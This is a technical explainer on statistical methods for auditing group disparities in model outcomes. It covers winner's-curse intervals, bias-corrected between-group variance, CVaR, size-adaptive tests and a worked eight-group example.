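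The interval contains every $\theta$ for which $D(\theta)$ is at most a critical value. With one clear leader, the critical value is 3.842, the square of 1.96, from the chi-squared distribution. At a two-way tie, the total misfit $D(\theta)$ tends to be larger because both groups' fitted rates may have to move, so the correct critical value is 4.245.

For $J$ tied groups, let $F_k$ be the distribution function of a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom, which is the sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables. The critical value is the $t$ that solves

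$$\sum_{k=1}^{J}\binom{J}{k}2^{-J}F_k(t) + 2^{-J}\left[1-(1-F_1(t))^J\right] = 0.95.$$

The sum covers samples in which $k$ of the tied groups have observed rates above the true rate, and the last term covers samples in which none do. For five tied groups, the solution is about 7.5. The method sets $J$ to the number of groups whose observed rates are within the cutoff of the highest observed rate.

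In PwC's audit, the cutoff is about 2.9 standard errors. White applicants fall within this cutoff and Black applicants, at 4.2 standard errors, do not, so $J = 2$. The resulting interval is 85.8% to 87.3%, compared with 85.6% to 87.3% for the simple method.

With two groups, the test for a tie hardly affects coverage. Always using the smaller critical value would still give 93.8% coverage at a tie, and always using the larger one would give 96.1% with a clear leader. With five groups, the choice matters more, because using 3.842 at a five-way tie gives only 77% coverage.

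The paper gives several rules for setting the cutoff for declaring a clear leader. For two groups of 500, the cutoff works out to 1.35 standard errors of the difference under the rule in the main text, 2.16 under the one in the simulations and 2.49 under the procedure for many groups. If the groups are exactly tied, the 1.35 cutoff would wrongly identify a clear leader in 18% of samples, and the 2.49 cutoff in 1%. Berman and colleagues claim only pointwise validity for the method, as for other methods that test for ties first.

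In their simulations, the empirical likelihood interval had close to 95% coverage in every case they tried. This included cases with binary outcomes and few people, where coverage was too low for single-split intervals and the hybrid interval described below. The intervals they built around bootstrap-corrected estimates took the most computing time and had worse coverage. Cross-fitting, described earlier as a way to remove bias, can also give intervals that are too narrow. At a two-way tie, its usual standard error is 13% too small because the formula treats the two halves' results as independent.

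### Intervals for the group that came out on top

A report that names the group with the highest observed rate usually needs an interval for that group's true rate. With two equally large groups, the ordinary 95% interval covers this rate in exactly 95% of large samples, regardless of the gap between the groups' true rates. With more groups, its coverage of this rate falls, as does its coverage of the highest true rate.

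The most direct solution is to compute intervals that hold for all groups at once and report the one for the top group. This is a simultaneous interval, which *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, calls a projection interval. It extends 2.24 standard errors in each direction for two independent groups, 2.57 for five and 2.80 for ten. It is valid however the groups are ranked, but it is wider than the ordinary interval even when one group is far ahead.

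Andrews and colleagues also derive a conditional interval, which accounts for the fact that a particular group won. Suppose the groups are independent and the runner-up's observed rate is $x_L$. The winner's observed rate, $x_W$, must be above $x_L$, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below $x_L$ cut off. If the winner's true rate is $\mu$ and its standard error is $\sigma$, the probability of a rate as high as the observed one is

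$$\frac{1 - \Phi\left((x_W - \mu)/\sigma\right)}{1 - \Phi\left((x_L - \mu)/\sigma\right)}.$$

The lower limit is the $\mu$ for which this equals 0.025, and the upper limit is the $\mu$ for which it equals 0.975. When the winning group has a wide lead, the cut-off removes almost nothing and the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one.

When the lead is very small, the interval becomes very wide. The top group in PwC's audit leads by 0.09 standard errors. If its true rate were 80%, more than 11 standard errors below its observed rate, it would rarely beat the runner-up's observed rate of 86.17%. But in 37% of the samples where it did, its lead would be this large. The method therefore can't rule out 80%, and its lower limit is 63%. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of p-values. To reject a candidate value at level $\alpha$, the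 winner's p-value must be less than $\alpha$ times the next smallest one, which is hard when the two are nearly equal.

Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, prove for normal data that any interval with guaranteed coverage conditional on which group won must have infinite expected width. When the winner's lead is small, the lower limit of the conditional interval is about 3.7/d standard errors below the winner's observed rate, where d is the lead in standard errors. Halving the lead doubles this distance, and tiny leads are common enough to make the average width infinite.

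The hybrid interval starts with a very cautious simultaneous interval, for example at the 99.5% level, and then applies the conditional method while assuming that the true rate lies inside it. The hybrid interval can therefore never be wider than the simultaneous interval. The second step uses a slightly stricter level to allow for the 0.5% chance that the assumption is wrong.

For the true pass rate of applicants of two or more races, the four methods give:

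| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% to 87.3% |
| Simultaneous | 84.8% to 87.6% |
| Conditional | 63.3% to 86.7% |
| Hybrid | 84.4% to 86.8% |

Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval as the default. They tested the methods on another selection problem, choosing neighbourhoods in the 50 largest US commuting zones by their estimated effect on children's later incomes. The ordinary intervals were 1.1 percentile points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.6 and the conditional ones 21.5. Intervals from shrinkage estimates covered the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the zone.

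The hybrid method's coverage guarantee is uniform, so in large samples it holds even when groups are nearly tied. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) tested similar intervals for quantities that the data can only bound. With 100 observations, the conditional, simultaneous and hybrid intervals had correct coverage, while the ordinary interval's coverage was too low.

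However, the hybrid interval's 95% coverage is an average over all the groups that could win. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the method no longer guarantees that coverage for each particular winner. If a group with a much lower true rate than the others happens to win, its observed rate must be far too high, and the hybrid interval will often miss the true rate.

Hoff and Tokdar show who might care about this with the example of a county that uses test scores to identify an underperforming school. The superintendent may be satisfied if the intervals are right on average, whichever school the data single out, but the staff of one school will want to know how often the interval is right when the data single out theirs. Likewise, a regulator who reads many audits may accept average coverage, but a group named as the worst served has reason to ask for coverage that holds in the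 cases where it is the group named. The only interval that provides such coverage may be too wide to be useful.

Other methods give an auditor intervals for more than one group. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) covers all the groups at once while keeping the intervals reasonably narrow for the winner and those close behind. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, study overlapping groups in clinical trials, where even two patient characteristics can define 136 candidate subgroups. They repeat the selection under many sets of random weights. In each set, a patient has the same weight in every subgroup the patient belongs to, so the simulated errors have the right correlations. Their coverage result requires a condition on how close the leading subgroups are to a tie, so near ties are a difficulty here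 too.

### Do the rates differ at all?

An interval for the highest rate cannot show whether the groups differ, because it gives no information about the lowest rate. With the simultaneous intervals, the auditor can conclude that two groups' true rates differ if their intervals do not overlap. The chance that any of these conclusions is wrong is at most 5%, however many pairs the auditor compares.

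In PwC's audit, the simultaneous intervals run from 69.7% to 70.8% for Asian applicants, 79.0% to 81.5% for Hispanic applicants, 82.0% to 84.4% for Black applicants, 85.6% to 86.7% for White applicants and 84.8% to 87.6% for applicants of two or more races. Only the last two overlap. The true gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore at least 14.8 percentage points, which is the lower limit for White applicants minus the upper limit for Asian applicants.

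Overlapping intervals do not show that two rates are equal. Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, so requiring no overlap is a stricter test than necessary. For the top two groups, a direct comparison does not show a difference either, because the interval given earlier for the gap between their true rates includes zero.

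## Which other summaries of group differences depend less on one extreme group?

A max-min gap or min-max ratio uses the rates of only two groups. Summaries that use every group depend less on one lucky or unlucky sample, and analysts can calculate the effect of sampling error on some of them and subtract it. But an average over groups can hide the one group that a system serves badly, and analysts look at extremes to find that group.

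A summary that uses every group can still be biased. Lum and colleagues simulated six measures: the max-min gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the largest distance from the average rate, the mean distance from it, the variance, and the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality. They split 5,000 people equally into 5 to 150 groups, spaced the true rates evenly from a chosen lower limit up to 90%, and ran each setting 1,000 times. All six measures were too high on average, and the bias grew as the number of groups increased and each group shrank.

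Sampling noise inflates the max-min gap much more than the mean distance from the average rate. Both should be zero for 100 groups of 50 people with a shared true rate of 80%, but the gap averages about 28 percentage points and the mean distance about 4.5.

### Between-group variance

Lum and colleagues chose the variance because its bias has a simple formula. If $\bar s$ is the plain average of the $G$ true rates, the between-group variance is

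$$V(s) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(s_g - \bar s)^2.$$

Each observed rate is the true rate plus an error that averages zero, so the average of $\hat p_g^2$ is $s_g^2 + \mathrm{SE}_g^2$. The sum of squared deviations equals $\sum_g \hat p_g^2$ minus $G$ times the squared average rate. If the groups' errors are independent, the first part is too high by $\sum_g \mathrm{SE}_g^2$ and the second by $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \mathrm{SE}_g^2$. Subtracting and dividing by $G-1$ gives

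$$E[V(\hat p)] = V(s) + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathrm{SE}_g^2.$$

The bias in the variance of the observed group rates is the average squared standard error, whether or not any groups are tied. An analyst can estimate and subtract this bias without knowing how far apart the true rates are. The maximum has no such correction because, unlike the variance, it is not a polynomial in the true rates.

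William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and Hedges and Olkin popularised it in 1985 for comparing the results of different studies. The usual estimate of the squared standard error, $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, is slightly too small, but dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the correction exact. When the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero, which brings back a small upward bias if the groups are equal.

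The correction matters most when the true rates are nearly equal. In the example of 100 groups of 50, where the true rates are all equal, the average squared standard error is 0.0032, so the uncorrected variance gives a standard deviation of 5.7 points when the true standard deviation is zero. If the true rates instead run from 10% to 90%, their variance is 0.055 and the bias is only about 7% of that.

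Bootstrap intervals need a further correction, because resampling adds a second error to each group's rate. Lum and colleagues show that the total variance of a bootstrap rate $\hat p^*_g$ is

$$\frac{2s_g(1-s_g)}{n_g} - \frac{s_g(1-s_g)}{n_g^2},$$

almost twice the variance of the observed rate. Subtracting only the ordinary amount leaves each bootstrap estimate too high by about the original bias. Their double-corrected estimator subtracts the full amount in every bootstrap sample:

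$$V(\hat p^*) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\frac{2}{n_g}-\frac{1}{n_g^2}\right)\hat p^*_g(1-\hat p^*_g).$$

The middle 95% of these values form the interval. Lum and colleagues tested this interval with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 people each or ranged from 10 to 90 people, and their true rates were either all 80% or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 1,000 samples.

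| Group sizes | True rates | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Coverage above 99% means that the intervals are wider than necessary when the groups are equal. The bootstrap still treats chance differences between groups as real, so with many equal groups its estimates spread about 1.7 times as widely as they should.

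Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 and tested it on the rest. The true positive rate here is the share of high earners the model correctly identified. The uncorrected intervals showed a clear disparity in this rate by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

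That result does not show that the model treats these groups equally. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them count towards the true positive rate. A disparity for that group would have to be very large to show up in this data.

The method has had little further testing, and there seems to be no published independent test of its double-corrected intervals. Lum and colleagues called for simulations that compare the method with other estimators of between-group variance. Slides on the same work in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) list a correction for the max-min gap as future work.

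Even a perfectly estimated variance can be small when one group is badly served. If one group's true rate is $D$ below the rate all the others share, the variance is $D^2/G$ and the standard deviation is $D/\sqrt{G}$. With 100 groups, a 30-point shortfall in one produces a standard deviation of only 3 points. The variance also does not identify the group or show whether its rate is high or low.

### Averaging over the worst-off share

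Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is a compromise between the worst case and the average. In finance it is the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, apply it to the distance between each group's rate and the average rate. The auditor gives each group a weight $w_g$, with weights that add up to 1. The distance is

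$$\Delta_g = \left|s_g - \sum_{j} w_j s_j\right|.$$

For a chosen share $q$ (the paper writes it as $1-\alpha$), the measure is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\,\max_{Q}\sum_{g \in Q} w_g\Delta_g,$$

where $Q$ can be any set of groups whose weights add up to at most $q$. With 20 equally weighted groups and $q = 25\%$, this is the average of the five largest distances. With $q = 1/G$ it is the largest distance alone, and with $q = 1$ it is the average over all groups. It never exceeds the largest distance, so a high CVaR proves that some group is far from the average, but a low one does not rule that out.

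This formula still gives an overestimate when applied to observed rates, for the same reason as the maximum, but averaging makes the overestimate smaller. With ten groups of equal size and the same true rate, the mean of the three highest observed rates is on average 1.07 standard errors too high, compared with 1.54 for the highest alone.

The main benefit of CVaR is that testing for a disparity can require fewer people. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish full equality from a disparity of at least $\epsilon$. For the largest distance, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the required sample grows in proportion to $G/\epsilon^2$ when the groups have equal weights and the auditor samples people at random. Their bound implies that detecting a distance of 10 points among 1,000 groups with a 1% error rate takes at least 33,000 people. For CVaR with a fixed $q$, the sample grows only in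 proportion to $\sqrt{G}/\epsilon^2$, so 100 times as many groups require only 10 times as many people.

Their test relies on a weighted version of the between-group variance, which is related to CVaR by

$$\sum_g w_g\Delta_g^2 \ge q\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q^2.$$

If the left side is close to zero, CVaR must be too. The test reports a disparity when its estimate of the left side reaches $q\epsilon^2/2$. Its unbiased estimate of $s_g^2$ is the share of pairs in the group in which both people succeeded, so two people per group are enough. Each group's estimate is very noisy, but the noise largely averages out over many groups. If the auditor can choose whom to sample, they can pick groups at random and test two people from each. The required sample size then doesn't depend on the number of groups, as long as no group has too large a weight.

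These savings depend on many groups being affected. If a quarter of 1,000 groups are 10 points from the average, their contributions to the variance add up, but a single such group contributes only a thousandth of $\epsilon^2$, and the test will almost never detect it. The test also only distinguishes equality from a disparity above $\epsilon$ and does not estimate the disparity's size.

CVaR also depends on how the groups are weighted. If the weights equal the groups' shares of the population, a group with 1% of the population and a distance of 30 points adds at most 1.2 points to the average over the worst quarter. A measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018 similarly multiplies each group's distance by its share of the data, so a distance of 70 points scores 0.007 when the group is 1% of the data and 0.14 when it is 20%. With a pass mark of 0.01, a model could misclassify every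 member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) objects to this feature. It argues that a fairness standard should never be lower for disadvantaged groups, which are often small in the data, and that a measure should not reward an organisation for having less data. Equal weights avoid this problem for CVaR.

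### Tests that adapt to group size

An auditor can test each group separately instead of summarising all groups in one number. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's rate with the rate of everyone else. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 successes and 30 failures, the paper uses the ordinary test, which reports a disparity when the difference between the two rates exceeds 1.96 times its standard error.

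The test for smaller groups is Bayesian. It starts from a flat prior, which in effect adds one success and one failure to each side of the comparison. It then draws many pairs of true rates that are plausible given the data and takes the middle 95% of their differences. The test reports a disparity if this interval excludes zero.

The Adult data show why small groups need separate treatment. One group in the test data had two members, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The ordinary interval for this group's difference from everyone else runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling two identical outcomes always produces the same rate. The Bayesian interval runs from −19.0 to 48.8 points.

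However, the flat prior makes small groups look better off than their data suggest, because it treats a rate of 50% as typical, while the model predicted a high income for only about 20% of people. The resulting interval of −19.0 to 48.8 does not contain the observed difference of −19.8. Using the training data to set the prior reduces this problem.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their tests with a fixed threshold of 10 points on 20 random splits of the Adult data and of COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records used to predict reoffending. The threshold flagged some small groups whose intervals included zero. It flagged one of these groups in about half the splits. It also missed a smaller but statistically significant disparity in a large group.

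They also calculated how large a group must be for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the test reports a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of people, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range below such limits a "no-power zone", where a group passes the test however badly the system treats it.

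The published procedure tests every group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups. It would report about five disparities among 100 groups with equal true rates.

Whether a lack of evidence counts for or against a model depends on which claim the auditor requires it to prove. Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate this with a minimum accuracy $c$ for every group. Their "optimist" calls a model fair unless the data show that some group falls below $c$, while their "pessimist" calls it unfair until the data show that every group exceeds $c$. The highest values of $c$ at which each would call the model fair are

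$$c_{\text{optimist}} = \min_g\left(\hat p_g + 1.64\,\mathrm{SE}_g\right), \qquad c_{\text{pessimist}} = \min_g\left(\hat p_g - 1.64\,\mathrm{SE}_g\right).$$

A very small group hardly affects the optimist's figure but can determine the pessimist's. In large samples, the pessimist's figure is also a valid 95% lower limit for the lowest true accuracy, even with no correction for the number of groups. This follows from the argument for one-sided bounds in the previous section.

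### Counting only the part beyond the interval

A yes-or-no test treats a barely significant disparity like an enormous one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) replaces the verdict with a number called the significant excess. If the confidence interval for a group's difference from everyone else runs from $\ell_g$ to $u_g$, the excess is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval:

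$$\mathcal{E}_g = \max(0,\; \ell_g,\; -u_g).$$

An interval from −16 to −4 points gives an excess of 4, and one from −16 to 2 gives zero. The overall measure is the average excess over all groups, with intervals from Ferrara and colleagues' method.

This measure nearly eliminates false disparities. When a group's true difference is zero, the excess averages only 0.02 standard errors in large samples, compared with 0.80 for the absolute observed difference. But it understates every clear disparity by about 1.96 standard errors, which is a larger reduction for smaller groups. If a group has an observed rate of 70% and everyone else has a rate of 80%, the excess is about 7 points for a group of 1,000 and 1 point for a group of 100. An organisation could therefore improve its score by collecting less data on the group, the kind of incentive Himmelreich and colleagues warn against.

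The measure can miss disparities in small groups. In the paper's simulation, some groups had a true positive rate 15 points below that of the main group. The measure detected this disparity from the training data about 9% of the time when a group had around five positive cases, about half the time when it had 30, and 95% of the time when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group with zero excess as "unresolved" and reporting its observed disparity, interval and size alongside the score. If an auditor suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper suggests examining how the system makes its decisions and what information it uses.

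The measure is mainly meant to guide training. Ordinary methods penalise a model for every observed disparity, including those caused by chance, while the new method, SAFER, mostly penalises those that the training data support. The researchers compared the settings of each method that at least halved the average excess, and SAFER's predictions had the lowest error on all five datasets. Its log loss was clearly lower than the next best method's on Adult (0.383 against 0.411), but only slightly lower on a German credit dataset (0.535 against 0.536). The comparison gives SAFER an advantage because its training targets an approximation of the measure used to judge the results.

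Another test on the German data, where almost none of the 31 groups had a statistically significant disparity, supports the general idea more directly. Removing the significance threshold from SAFER and applying a strong penalty raised the log loss from 0.53 to 0.69, which is no better than giving everyone a 50% chance. With the threshold in place, the same penalty barely raised the log loss.

Another option is to estimate the groups' rates together. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) do this with regression in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, because separate estimates require more people per group than most evaluation datasets contain.

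### One set of groups, different verdicts

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 5,000 people in eight groups and finds these accuracies:

| Group | People | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 984 | 82% |
| B | 1,200 | 972 | 81% |
| C | 800 | 656 | 82% |
| D | 800 | 608 | 76% |
| E | 400 | 324 | 81% |
| F | 400 | 328 | 82% |
| G | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| H | 20 | 13 | 65% |

Group H has the lowest accuracy but only 20 members, while Group D has 800 members and an accuracy much closer to that of the other groups. The next table applies the summaries to these results.

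| Summary | Result | Group with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min gap | 17 points | H |
| Min-max ratio | 0.79 | H |
| Corrected standard deviation between groups | 4.1 points (95% interval 0 to about 12) | H |
| CVaR, worst quarter, equal weights | 8.5 points | H |
| CVaR, worst quarter, weighted by group size | 3.6 points | D |
| Size-adaptive tests | Disparity for D only | D |
| Average significant excess | 0.3 points | D |
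| Optimist's minimum accuracy | 78% | D |
| Pessimist's minimum accuracy | 48% | H |

An auditor who applies the 0.8 threshold would flag the model because of H. The size-adaptive tests flag it because of D, whose accuracy is 5.5 points below everyone else's (interval 2.3 to 8.6). D's disparity is still significant after its p-value is multiplied by eight to correct for the number of groups. The double-corrected interval for the standard deviation includes zero, so an auditor who relied on it alone would conclude that the groups might be equal and would overlook D. H's large sampling error makes the standard deviation estimate too imprecise to reveal D's smaller disparity.

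CVaR is the summary most sensitive to how the groups are weighted. When they are weighted by size, H contributes only a quarter of a point to the result. With equal weights, H lowers the average rate so much that A, C and F, the groups with the highest accuracy, are further from the average than D is. Because CVaR counts distance in either direction, the worst quarter then consists of H and one of those three groups. An auditor concerned only with poor service could instead average the lowest rates, which are those of H and D.

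For H, the Bayesian interval for the difference runs from about −38 to 1 points. A group with the same true accuracy as everyone else would do this badly in about 8% of samples, so the data neither establish a disparity nor rule out a severe one. Neither a significant excess of zero nor a 17-point gap describes this uncertainty well. *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups*, a study of bias in educational data, recommends reporting confidence intervals and at least two metrics instead of a single verdict on whether bias is present. Here, an auditor could report D's disparity as established and H's as unresolved, then test more members of H. If H's true accuracy is 65%, a sample of about 60 people would have an 80% chance of showing that it is lower than everyone else's.
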